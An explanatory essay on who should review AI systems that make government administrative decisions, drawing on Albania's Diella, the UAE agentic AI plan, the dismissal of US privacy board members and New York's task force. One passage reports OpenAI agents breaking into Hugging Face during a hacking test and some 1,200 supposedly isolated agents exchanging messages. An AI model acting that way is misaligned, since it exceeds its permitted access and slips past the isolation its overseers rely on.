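# Oversight committees for AI systems that govern: who evaluates an AI administrator, and what a review body should do when it fails

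## What an AI administrator is and who answers for it

An AI administrator is an AI system that makes or carries out government administrative decisions with little or no human approval of each case. It handles ordinary decisions, such as whether a household gets housing support, which firm wins a road contract or whether a licence lapses. Computers have applied fixed rules to such cases for decades. Newer systems can also read documents, compare bids and answer applicants in plain language, and some governments now want them to act on the results. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister in September 2025 and promised that it would judge public tenders. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2026 that AI agents, systems that carry out a chain of tasks without a person directing each step, would run half of its government operations within two years.

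An AI administrator involves four parties. The designer is the company, agency or team that built the system and maintains it. The deploying authority is the public body in whose name the system acts and which is legally responsible for it. The review body is a committee, board or office that evaluates the system and is independent of those who build and run it. The people affected include applicants and others, such as a firm that loses a tender because a rival was scored wrongly, or a family that never applied because it could not complete the online form. In practice the parties overlap. One state agency can design a system, run it and report on how well it works, which leaves the system with no independent review.

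### Three degrees of delegation

How much a review body has to worry about depends first on how much the authority has handed over to the AI system. In a hypothetical case, a cleaner applies for housing benefit in March. She takes home 1,200 euros a month, and the income limit is 1,800. Her employer had underpaid her by 300 euros a month for ten months and has just repaid the 3,000 euros, so her March bank statement shows 4,200. The law requires the authority to spread back pay over the months in which she earned it, which puts her income at 1,500 euros a month, so she qualifies. But the AI system counts the whole 4,200 as one month's income.

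If the system only advises, it flags the income as possibly too high and suggests that the caseworker refuse the claim. She may open the bank statement, see an entry marked as back pay and grant the claim, or she may miss the entry and refuse. Either way, an official has read the file and made the decision, and the cleaner can appeal against that official's judgement.

If a person must approve each decision, the system writes the refusal, including the letter, and holds it until an officer releases it. Legally, this looks much like advice, because a person made the decision. In practice, the decision now depends a good deal on what the officer's screen shows and how long her queue is. An officer who clears 400 cases in a working day has about a minute for each. She is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubts.

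If the system carries out decisions without approval, it refuses the claim, sends the letter and closes the file. It sends the same letter to everyone else who received back pay that month. If the cleaner appeals, the person who handles the appeal may be the first to look at the case.

The definition of an AI administrator includes the words "little or no" because approval that takes a minute is close to no approval at all. The degree of delegation also doesn't show how high the stakes are. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation and give ministers recommendations. It falls outside the definition because it only advises, but one bad recommendation that a cabinet adopts could do more harm than a year of wrongly refused benefit claims.

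### Accountability needs someone who can answer

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). In his narrow sense, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a review body. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A committee that receives an annual report but may not ask about it is not a forum under this definition.

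A machine cannot take the actor's place. A language model asked why it refused the claim will produce a fluent reason, but that reason is another output and may not describe the computation that led to the refusal. Logs are better evidence. They can show that the system counted 4,200 euros as one month's income, but they don't show that this was the right way to count it. That justification has to come from whoever wrote or accepted the rule.

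The harder obstacle is imposing consequences on the system. An authority can retrain it or switch it off, and either may be right, but these are repairs rather than penalties. The system loses no salary or reputation, and the losses fall on the authority and the claimants.

The law can hold a company to account, though it is not a human being, because it has directors whom a court can summon and owners who lose money, and both have a reason to act differently next time. A legislature could give an AI system legal personality and an insurance fund, which would help the cleaner by paying her arrears. But legal personality would mainly give another party to blame to the people who chose the income rule, and perhaps to people who had known for months that it was wrong. The same problem would arise in the more speculative case of future systems with goals that a threat of shutdown would frustrate.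 The designer would have trained such a system and the authority would have installed it, so a forum that punished only the system would hold neither of them to account.

So the machine is evidence in this relation, and the deploying authority is the actor that the cleaner can hold to account. The designer answers to the authority under its contract or mandate. Both should have to answer to the review body, if only because each has an interest in blaming the other.

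### Failure against law, specification or purpose

What they have to answer for depends on how the system failed. If the specification, the document that tells the designer what to build, says to spread back pay and the system doesn't, that is a failure against specification. Testing will reveal it if the tests include a case with back pay, and the designer has to fix it.

Now suppose the specification itself says to use the latest month's deposits. The system follows it and passes every test, but every refusal of this kind is unlawful. The engineers can't detect this failure against law from their test results, so somebody has to compare the specification with the statute. The fault lies chiefly with the authority that ordered or accepted the wrong rule.

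Even that comparison can miss a failure against purpose. Suppose the system obeys the law and its specification, which both allow it to close a claim if the applicant has not uploaded a bank statement within five days. Cleaners without a scanner give up. Processing times and payment errors fall, but fewer people who need housing support receive it. No single decision is wrong, and the people who could complain have left the process.

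These can also conflict. If the specification contains the unlawful rule but a programming error makes the system spread the back pay anyway, the system breaks its specification but obeys the law. A diligent engineer who fixes the error would make the system unlawful. This may happen if a review body reports a "failure" without saying which standard the system failed to meet.

### Diella in Albania

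Diella, Albania's AI minister, started on 19 January 2025 as the virtual assistant of e-Albania, the state's portal for online services, according to the Albanian Government. By that September, the government had counted 972,000 interactions with Diella and 36,000 documents carrying its digital seal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built the assistant and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to a wire report in El País (Uruguay), *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

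On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would become minister for public procurement. It would assess each tender submission "independently and objectively", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). But the cabinet list that President Bajram Begaj approved on 15 September did not include Diella. The decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, as DW reported in *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Rama has also said that his government delegates only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions. El País reports this statement in *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), along with his promise of tenders entirely free of corruption. The announcement seems to give Diella the job of execution,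 or something close to it, whereas Rama's statement about delegation describes an advisory role.

In practice, Diella falls short of both. A month after the appointment, an IT specialist, Besmir Semanaj, told DW that it was "just a chatbot", and the government had published nothing about its training data, code or human supervision. Almost a year on, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network still could not establish what role Diella had in tenders. According to El País (Uruguay), the director of the Public Procurement Agency told the network that the project was "still in development" and that the draft technical specifications had only just been finished. Diella's presentation of a new model of centralised procurement in November 2026, which 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* says was made by video message, was a spokesperson's work.

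On the public evidence, Diella is not an AI administrator. Issuing the sealed documents is the closest it comes to being one. If no official looks at each document before it goes out, a machine is carrying out an administrative act, though probably one that involves little judgment.

The opposition asked early on whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or aided a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Prosecutors have pursued the heads of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, but in a case about tenders. Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, SPAK, began with 12 AKSHI tenders, mostly for server maintenance, because it suspected that the winners had been fixed in advance, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*. By 16 December 2025, it had obtained measures against eight people, including house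 arrest for AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi (Tirana Times, 2025). The inquiry has since grown to 19 tenders worth about 59 million euros, and both women deny the accusations, Proto Thema's *Χιονοστιβάδα αποκαλύψεων στην Αλβανία* reports. Prosecutors have seized assets worth 40 million euros from five of the accused, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. These remain accusations, and El País (Uruguay) notes that there is no sign that anyone used Diella itself for irregularities.

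The case therefore proves nothing about the software, but it does bear on who can vouch for it. Rama argues for Diella on the grounds that technology has no friends and accepts no coffees. But a system that scores bids uses criteria that people set, and prosecutors allege that the heads of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, used unlawful criteria to favour companies in the agency's own tenders. A review body that had to rely on AKSHI's word about Diella would have a problem even if a court acquitted everyone.

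Thirty-nine opposition deputies from the Democratic Party also asked the Constitutional Court to annul the Diella clauses in two presidential decrees. They argued that the president had created a ministerial structure that neither the Constitution nor any law provides for. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November (24 Orë, *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*, 2026).

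It rejected the request without deciding whether Albania may have a virtual minister. The court looked at three legal routes to that question, and Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains why it found each one closed:

- The court can review general legal rules. The Diella clauses address one named person, the prime minister, and in the majority's view lay down no general rule and create no new powers by themselves.
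- It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers. The deputies, a fifth of parliament, had not identified any constitutional power of their own that the decrees infringed, so they lacked standing.
- It can examine whether an office-holder was eligible. The decrees, as the majority read them, appoint Diella to no constitutional office. The court described it as an AI platform without legal personality and without the capacity to act independently.

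Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They wanted a decision on the merits, and they thought a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, so presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image. Another judge agreed with the result but thought the first ground was sufficient. He warned that ruling on matters the deputies had not raised might make it harder for anyone to bring them before the court later.

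The majority's side remarks matter more than the outcome for the question of who answers. The court wrote that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The body or official to whom the law gave the power remains responsible and cannot use the technology as an excuse. So if Diella one day scores bids, whoever holds the legal power to award the contract answers for the award. This fills a gap, because the decree makes Rama responsible for Diella's functioning, which is different from answering for a particular contract.

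This meets only half of Bovens's definition, though. The remarks identify the actor, but the same judgment turned away the people who had asked for a forum. The court also said that institutions must provide human and institutional oversight, and that it must be possible to suspend a system if its data may have been manipulated or compromised. That condition covers tampering but does not obviously cover a system that makes errors without it, and in Radio Nacional's account the court does not say who would order the suspension.

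### The programme in the United Arab Emirates

The Emirati plan is much larger, and its language is bolder. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. A progress review in May described models that make decisions "independently", according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). If those words are meant literally, the country intends to run hundreds of AI administrators.

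Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and deputy prime minister, oversees the programme, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs its taskforce. Within each ministry or agency, a team headed by its own minister or chief carries out the change. The same team sets the targets and indicators of success, under the framework described in WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). In September, Sheikh Mansour chaired a ministerial council that reviewed the project's strategy and the results of its first phase, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). These officials do supervise the programme, perhaps energetically, but everyone the April and May announcements name as a supervisor is also responsible for making it happen, and neither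 announcement mentions a review body in the sense defined above. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* adds that the country lacks democratic checks and has limited press freedom, so the forums that might make up for a missing review body are also weak.

During the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on how well they adopt the change, how fast they implement the new standards, and how well they understand AI and use its tools. The head of a benefits agency might learn in the fourteenth month that the new system refuses everyone with back pay. He would have a reason to leave it running, because suspending it would count against him at his next assessment, and the claimants it harms do not assess him.

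Some parts of the plan discourage haste. The April framework sets out a phased rollout with continuous assessment of performance and impact. The strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November 2026 aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, as WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports. An official who rushed out a faulty system would in principle miss that target. But WAM gives no baseline for the 90% and does not say who will measure it. The number of services moved is easier to count, so officials seem likely to put speed ahead of quality.

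So far the programme has mostly been preparation. Its first phase covered training, surveying services and setting priorities. The November strategy introduced FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. It also set a date of March 2027 for Mira, an assistant through which people will ask for government services in their own words. Two days later the government named 17 companies and institutions as FedAI's first partners (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*).

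The wording of the goal has also changed. In April it was autonomous decision-making. By August the slogan was "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The November strategy describes models "supported by" agentic AI across half of operations, services and procedures. This may be loose drafting, since the crown prince of Dubai repeated the older wording that same week, or it may be a quiet retreat to a more achievable goal. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% is within reach if it means AI-assisted or AI-enabled services, but that trust, governance and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Under the looser reading, the government could meet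 its target with systems that only advise. Outsiders can't tell how many AI administrators there are to review until the government publishes whether the agents in each service advise, wait for approval or act.

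## Who sits on the review body, who appoints it and who can dismiss it

A government that wants an AI administrator checked from outside the programme can set up a new body or give the job to an existing one. The main candidates differ in what they know, whom they depend on and how quickly they can act. The speeds below are rough because they vary with local law.

| Body | What it knows | Whom it depends on | How fast it can act |
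|---|---|---|---|
| Committee inside the deploying authority | The rules, the files and the system's daily faults | The head of the authority, who appoints and promotes its members | Hours or days |
| Appointed expert panel | Software, statistics and perhaps the relevant law | Whoever appoints its members, and the authority for data | Weeks or months |
| Ombudsman or audit office answering to parliament | Complaints (ombudsman) or spending and procedures (audit office) | Parliament, for appointment and money | Months, sometimes over a year |
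| Court | The law, and the facts that the parties bring | Someone with standing to sue | Days for an interim order, often years for a final judgment |
| Citizens' panel chosen by lot | What it is like to live with the decisions | The organisers, who choose its question and its witnesses | Months to convene, after which it disbands |

In the case of the cleaner with back pay, the internal committee would probably notice the error first, because appeals officers in the same building keep overturning the same refusal. But its members would have to report it to the person who decides their promotion. An expert panel, such as the one that reviews agencies' AI projects in New South Wales, would find the error if it tested the system with a back-pay case. If the unlawful rule is in the specification, a court can settle the matter, but only if somebody with standing sues. The Albanian deputies who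 challenged Diella did not have standing.

The ombudsman and the court never hear from a cleaner who gives up because she has no scanner. An audit office could find her case by sampling closed files, and a panel of residents might well ask why the deadline is five days.

Different review bodies tend to catch different kinds of failure. The Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance's *AI in the Public Service* (2021) proposed a similar division of work at international level, with a scientific body for research and an arbitral body for disputes. Within one country, a permanent expert office would probably work best. It would answer to parliament, receive complaints data from the ombudsman, and be able to take legal questions to court and convene a citizens' panel when a dispute is about the AI system's purpose.

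### Experts and the people affected

The people who best understand a system have often worked for its designer. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, concede this about the outside supervisors they want inside AI laboratories, and add that those who haven't yet worked for a laboratory may do so later. The second problem is easy to overlook. An evaluator who hopes for a job with the designer next year has as much reason to be gentle as one who left it last year. They recommend fixed terms, declared interests, technical advice from outside the laboratory and a cooling-off period before anyone moves between the supervisor's team and the laboratory's payroll. (Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may gain if such review spreads.)

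These rules would also suit the designers of AI administrators, but there are fewer experts to choose from. Perhaps forty people know the code of a national benefits system, and they all work for one contractor. A strict two-year ban would exclude them while their knowledge is fresh. A review body could instead hire former designers as staff or call them as witnesses, without giving them a vote on systems they helped build. They could still explain where the logs have gaps, and the voting members would not be judging their own work.

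Without technically skilled people, the review body may be outmatched. The Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance found that public agencies rarely have the technical skills they need and that large technology companies have more expertise and bargaining power.

A committee chosen only for technical skill can miss problems, though. Engineers and lawyers may confirm that every refusal of housing benefit follows the rules but never ask who stopped applying, and few of them will have claimed the benefit themselves. A seat or two for claimants would help, but the other members can outvote them, and one claimant can't speak for everyone. Choosing members by lot gives a broader mix, but those members depend on experts to explain the system to them. How accurately such groups judge is a separate question that has to be tested.

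Who should vote depends on the question. Whether the system spreads back pay correctly is a factual question that technicians can answer. How many eligible people may miss out in exchange for faster processing is a choice about whose interests count, and engineers have no special claim to make it. Parliament has the best claim, but parliaments seldom debate details such as a five-day deadline for bank statements.

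### Six tests of independence

A well-chosen membership does little good if the people under review control it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, where a separate team, under separate managers and with a separate budget, checks any software whose failure could kill astronauts. For a public review body, six tests cover the ground:

- **Appointment.** Can one minister or one party choose all the members?
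- **Term.** Do members stay on after the government that chose them has gone, and do they need its favour for a second term?
- **Budget.** Who can cut the money, and how soon would the cut hurt?
- **Staff.** Does the body hire its own people, or borrow them from an authority to which they will return?
- **Reporting line.** Who sees the findings first, and can that person change them or hold them back?
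- **Dismissal.** Who can remove a member, and on what grounds?

A review body can pass five of these tests and still fail if a minister can dismiss its members without giving a reason. Suppose parliament appoints five experts from several parties for six years, fixes their budget in law, and lets them hire their own staff and publish whatever they like, but the minister has that power. In its second year, the board finds that thousands of refusals were unlawful. Every member knows they could lose their post for signing the report. The minister may not need to dismiss anyone, because cautious members who depend on the salary could soften the report themselves. The British Post Office went further and dismissed the outside investigators it had hired to examine its Horizon accounting system.

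The reporting line can undo the other five in the same way. Members whom nobody can dismiss still achieve little if they must send each draft to the ministry for a factual check with no deadline.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Congress tasked the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board with checking that counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. The board reviews large, technical and mostly secret government systems, though not AI administrators, and the people those systems single out rarely find out. In a Brennan Center article written during the Biden administration, Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey proposed the board as a model for overseeing AI in national security.

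The president nominates the five members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board for their expertise, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party, and they serve for six years. The board can see classified documents and question agency staff, but its resources were weaker than its powers. In 2023 it had 12.3 million dollars and 25 staff, one of whom it identified as a technologist. Only the chair worked full-time. Since its creation, the board had produced eight public reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-ups. At that pace, an AI administrator could make many wrong decisions between reports. Patel and Toomey wanted full-time members, higher pay for technical staff and machine-learning expertise on the board.

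The statute had no provision on dismissal. On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, a White House personnel official emailed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and asked them to resign within two days. They didn't, and lost their posts, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that a third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, also lost her post, and that LeBlanc could have stayed until 2028.

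That left one active member, the Republican Beth Williams, on a board that needs three for a quorum. She told a conference in February 2025 that it was still "open for business", because staff could continue projects the board had already approved. The board could not officially open new ones. Members of Congress said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the loss of the quorum was "crippling the Board and hampering congressional oversight". Williams also announced that the board would join the administration's investigation of government work against disinformation, a priority of the president's supporters (Hendrix, 2025, *Watching the Watchers*). The removals seem to have affected which subjects the board took up as well as how much it could do.

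LeBlanc and Felten sued over their dismissal. In May 2025 District Judge Reggie Walton ordered their reinstatement, reasoning that dismissal at will was incompatible with the design of a nonpartisan, expert board. On 1 July the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The judges held that Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to restrict the president's power to remove officials, and the board's statute contains none. Courts sometimes infer protection from removal for members of bodies that decide cases, but this board only analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten warned that the board would have no quorum without them. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard similar warnings about other agencies and had still suspended orders reinstating their members.

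The appeals court then put the case on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). That dispute concerned the Federal Trade Commission, whose members did have written protection against dismissal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could dismiss them anyway, and overturned a 1935 precedent. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that one exception remains, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

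LeBlanc and Felten must therefore show that Congress meant to protect them and that the Constitution allows it. The surviving exception may help with the constitutional question, since their board cannot order anyone to do anything. On what Congress meant, their lawyer told the appeals court in November 2026 that it had signalled its intention to keep the board independent by moving it out of the Executive Office of the President and deleting a crucial clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). By then the two had missed almost 22 months on the board, which a victory would not restore.

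The board's staff has kept working, and in April 2026 it issued a report on Section 702, a surveillance law that Congress was about to renew or let lapse. It found that the FBI had followed the latest rules for searching the data for Americans in 98.5% of cases, and that such searches had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026). These figures may be entirely right, but outsiders can't tell whether the dismissed members would have asked harder questions, or whether a damning report would have been published. That also hurts the FBI, because fewer people will believe praise from a board that has lost its critics.

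Staff may also be less secure than they appear. The Trump administration has dismissed hundreds of civil servants outside the usual procedures. In March 2026, the board that hears federal employees' appeals accepted the government's argument in a case about two immigration judges and held that Congress may not restrict the president's removal power. The judges' lawyer says the argument could apply to every civil servant, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. The judges' appeal was due for argument in autumn 2026.

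### An informal line to the White House

A change in a review body's reporting line can be harder to notice than a dismissal, because it can be made in a phone call. In November 2026 the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department division that tests AI for the US government, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI assesses new AI models before agencies or companies build services on them, so it is further removed from an AI administrator than a benefits review board would be, but its reporting line is vulnerable in much the same way.

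The report relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It receives 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his successor resigned a few months later. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director.

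The new arrangement may not be why the centre has stopped publishing its safety reports. Congress was already asking about the missing reports in August, and the Associated Press describes the White House request only as recent. A shortage of staff, the lack of a director or an earlier instruction could also explain why the reports stopped. The Associated Press reports no instance of anyone changing a finding.

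An informal reporting line is hard to check because it leaves few records. With a formal line, a parliament can ask for the memo that transmitted a draft and compare the draft with the published text, but a conversation may leave nothing to compare. The review body can partly remedy this by logging every contact with the government about its findings and publishing the log with the report. The centre is part of the executive branch whichever office it reports to, so the request may change little in law. But in practice it matters a great deal whether the first reader of a critical finding is a technical supervisor or someone whose job is to protect the president's programme.

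### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Payment can influence a reviewer's findings even when the payer asks for nothing. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in a fraud, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen millions, and Andersen approved its accounts. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the case to argue against letting AI laboratories pay their own evaluators. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, citing bank supervision as a model. But a bank can't stop paying its supervisor when they disagree, and the supervisor can go from asking questions to issuing orders.

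The paper proposes a pooled fund so that no laboratory pays the people who examine it. All participating laboratories would contribute, and an independent body, which doesn't exist yet, would pay the evaluators. The laboratories could start with a contract, though the paper accepts that a contract binds only those who sign it and that lasting supervision needs a law.

For AI administrators, the obvious version is a levy on the authorities that use them. Suppose twenty authorities together spend 400 million euros a year on such systems and each pays 1% of its spending into the fund, giving the reviewers 4 million. An authority that spends 20 million contributes 200,000, or 5% of the total, so it can do little damage by threatening to withhold its share.

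Unlike laboratories, which are separate companies with their own money, ministries share a treasury, so a finance minister who dislikes the reviewers can cut all twenty contributions at once. If one state agency builds and runs nearly every system, the pool has only one contributor to begin with. A levy therefore protects the reviewers only if the law fixes the rate and the money reaches them without passing through the government's annual budget. Even a levy that meets both conditions addresses only one of the six tests.

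### The democratic objection

Each of these protections limits the power of ministers, who in a democracy have a mandate. A party might campaign on faster benefits, win, and install an AI administrator to deliver them. Five unelected experts could then obstruct that plan, and voters couldn't remove them if they were wrong. American courts have made this argument against such protections. The D.C. Circuit warned that wrongly shielding the president's appointees from him would cut a "key constitutional link between the People and their elected President". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that subordinates must be removable if they are to answer to the president, and the president to the people, as Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the ruling raised the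 president above the other branches of government.

One reply is that the legislature is elected too. LeBlanc and Felten's *Complaint* (2025) argues that Congress can't get candid advice from members who fear dismissal for criticising the executive, and that it can't oversee or legislate properly without such advice. Voters also need to hear about a minister's unlawful refusals before they can hold the minister to account, and a minister who controls the review body controls much of what they hear. On this view, an independent report makes the government more accountable to voters.

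The reply works well for a body that investigates and publishes, but less well for one that can order a system to stop, because such an order replaces the minister's decision instead of just making it harder to defend, as a report does. A review body with that power needs some democratic check, which should not come from the minister under review. Parliament could remove members for stated misconduct, perhaps by a two-thirds vote. It could also let the minister overrule an order, provided the minister does so publicly, gives written reasons and answers for the result.

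The choice may be starker in the United States. After *Slaughter*, a board has the best chance of lawful protection from dismissal if it exercises no executive power. A board that could suspend a benefits system would almost certainly exercise such power, and the president could then dismiss its members at will. (The Federal Reserve has kept its independence for now.) Congress might therefore have to choose between a protected board that can only report and a stronger one whose members the president can dismiss, unless it leaves the power to suspend the system to a court. Countries whose parliaments can appoint and remove an auditor themselves can more easily combine protection from dismissal with the power to suspend.

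## What the review body must see and how it tests the system

A review body's independence is of little use if the authority decides what the body sees. New York City set up one of the first public bodies to examine automated decisions, but it worked for 18 months and saw almost nothing of the systems.

### New York's task force

In May 2018 Mayor Bill de Blasio convened the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, which the city council had required in a bill it passed in December 2017. Among other things, the task force had to recommend how agencies should explain automated decisions, how to tell whether a system harms some groups more than others, and what to do if it does. The task force said in its final report (2019) that it had reviewed four real examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

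The law that created New York City's task force on automated decision-making left it weak. Council member James Vacca's original proposal included a source code requirement, according to InfoQ's *New York Creates Task Force to Examine Automated Decision Making* (2018), but the council settled for a study. Agencies could withhold anything whose disclosure would reveal proprietary information, interfere with law enforcement or compromise public safety. All three chairs were city officials, and the police and other agencies that used automated decision systems had seats.

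The task force's members disagreed about whether they needed to look at real systems. Some strongly believed they did, while others doubted that the city could identify examples or lawfully show them. The legal definition covered any computerised algorithm that makes or helps to make decisions, which arguably includes a spreadsheet that adds up a column. The task force discussed alternatives for months and agreed on none.

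In *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), members and observers told Nextgov that New York City's task force on automated decision systems never obtained even basic information about the systems already in use. A city spokesperson replied in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* that the group had reviewed specific examples and reached "overwhelming consensus" on its main recommendations. Both accounts can be true, since people can agree on general principles without knowing what they will apply to. But the members could only guess at bias in the systems, as the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Automated Decision System Task Force* (2019) points out. The AI Now Institute (2019), whose co-director sat on the task force, also called the public record of the task force's work insufficient.

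The task force's main recommendation was a central structure that would set priorities and collect reports from agencies. This structure would gather the information that the task force itself had needed at the start. The mayor's office announced the first part of it soon afterwards, according to Human Rights Watch.

### Seven kinds of evidence

A review body should therefore have a complete list of the systems in use before anyone asks it for recommendations. It also needs seven things for each system it examines.

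| Evidence | What goes undetected without it |
|---|---|
| Specification, with the legal basis of each rule | An unlawful rule that the system follows perfectly |
| Versions and change log | Which cases an error affected, and who introduced it |
| Case records | Decisions that don't fit the facts in the file |
| Action logs | What the system looked up, skipped or changed on the way to a decision |
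| Appeals and their outcomes | Errors that officials are already correcting one at a time |
| Costs, including applicants' time | Work that has moved to appeals staff, charities or the applicants themselves |
| The right to run its own tests | Errors in rare cases, and whatever the designer chose not to test |

Two gaps at the Dutch justice ministry show the value of the first two, although neither involved an AI administrator. The Netherlands Court of Audit describes both in its May 2026 report, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*. Prosecutors have a legal duty to tell victims who want to follow their case what the suspect is charged with. Nobody had built that duty into the case system, so no victim received the information automatically. An omission like that shows up only when someone compares the software with the statute.

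The other gap concerned convictions under the wrong name. Staff at the agency that keeps the register of people in the criminal justice system had sometimes changed the name on a final conviction because they suspected the judgment named the wrong person. They kept no record of which cases they had changed. The court knows of at least 867 convictions under a wrong name, but the ministry still can't say what the total is. Some innocent people may have a stranger's crime on their record, and they are hard to find without a log of the changes.

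An authority can't give a review body evidence that it never obtained. The Dutch agency for identity data outsourced the development and management of a system that judges the quality of passport photographs, but its contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm. As a result, the agency could not check whether the system still worked properly, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). The authority should write the review body's access into the contract before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. This also makes it harder for a designer to withhold information later by claiming trade secrets.

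The review body should have access to subcontractors as well as the designer, because the designer may not know how the whole system works. One company trains the model, another adapts it, and a third may connect it to the authority's databases. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that no single party in such a chain understands the whole system, partly because each keeps what it knows about the risks confidential. (Microsoft funded their research.) The review body may be the only party with a reason to combine what each company knows.

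### What an agent leaves in its logs

Traditional benefits software keeps a short record of the data it received, the rule it applied and the result. An AI agent chooses its own steps. In the case of the cleaner with back pay, it might open her bank statement, query the tax register, ask a second agent to classify the deposits, compare the total with the limit, and write and send the letter. If each claim took 40 steps, an authority with two million claims a year would produce 80 million log entries.

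The error may be in a single early entry, where the second agent labels the 3,000 euros as this month's salary. Every later step would be correct if that label were. A reviewer who looks only at the end of the log sees an income of 4,200 euros, a limit of 1,800 and a refusal, and has no reason to object. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to work backwards to the first entry that doesn't match the documents. Checking the next claim may not help much either, because the agent can process it differently.

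Messages between agents add to the volume of records to review. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (August 2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A benefits agency is unlikely to have an incident this serious, but its reviewers could not read its logs line by line either.

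The review body's job is easier if the system gives every step a case number and records the software version, the data it read and the action it took. The log should be kept where the agents can't edit it. A reviewer can then use those records to replay a case and search for others with the same label. Software can help with the search, but the review body then has to test that software too.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

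Someone still has to decide which cases to look at. The American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two approaches in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In "police patrol" oversight, the overseer inspects a sample of activity on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, which take less of its time and effort and direct its attention to problems voters care about.

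Alarms work less well for an AI administrator, because they depend on people knowing that something has gone wrong. A firm that loses a tender may never see how the system scored its rival. A household that receives too much money has no reason to complain until the authority asks for it back.

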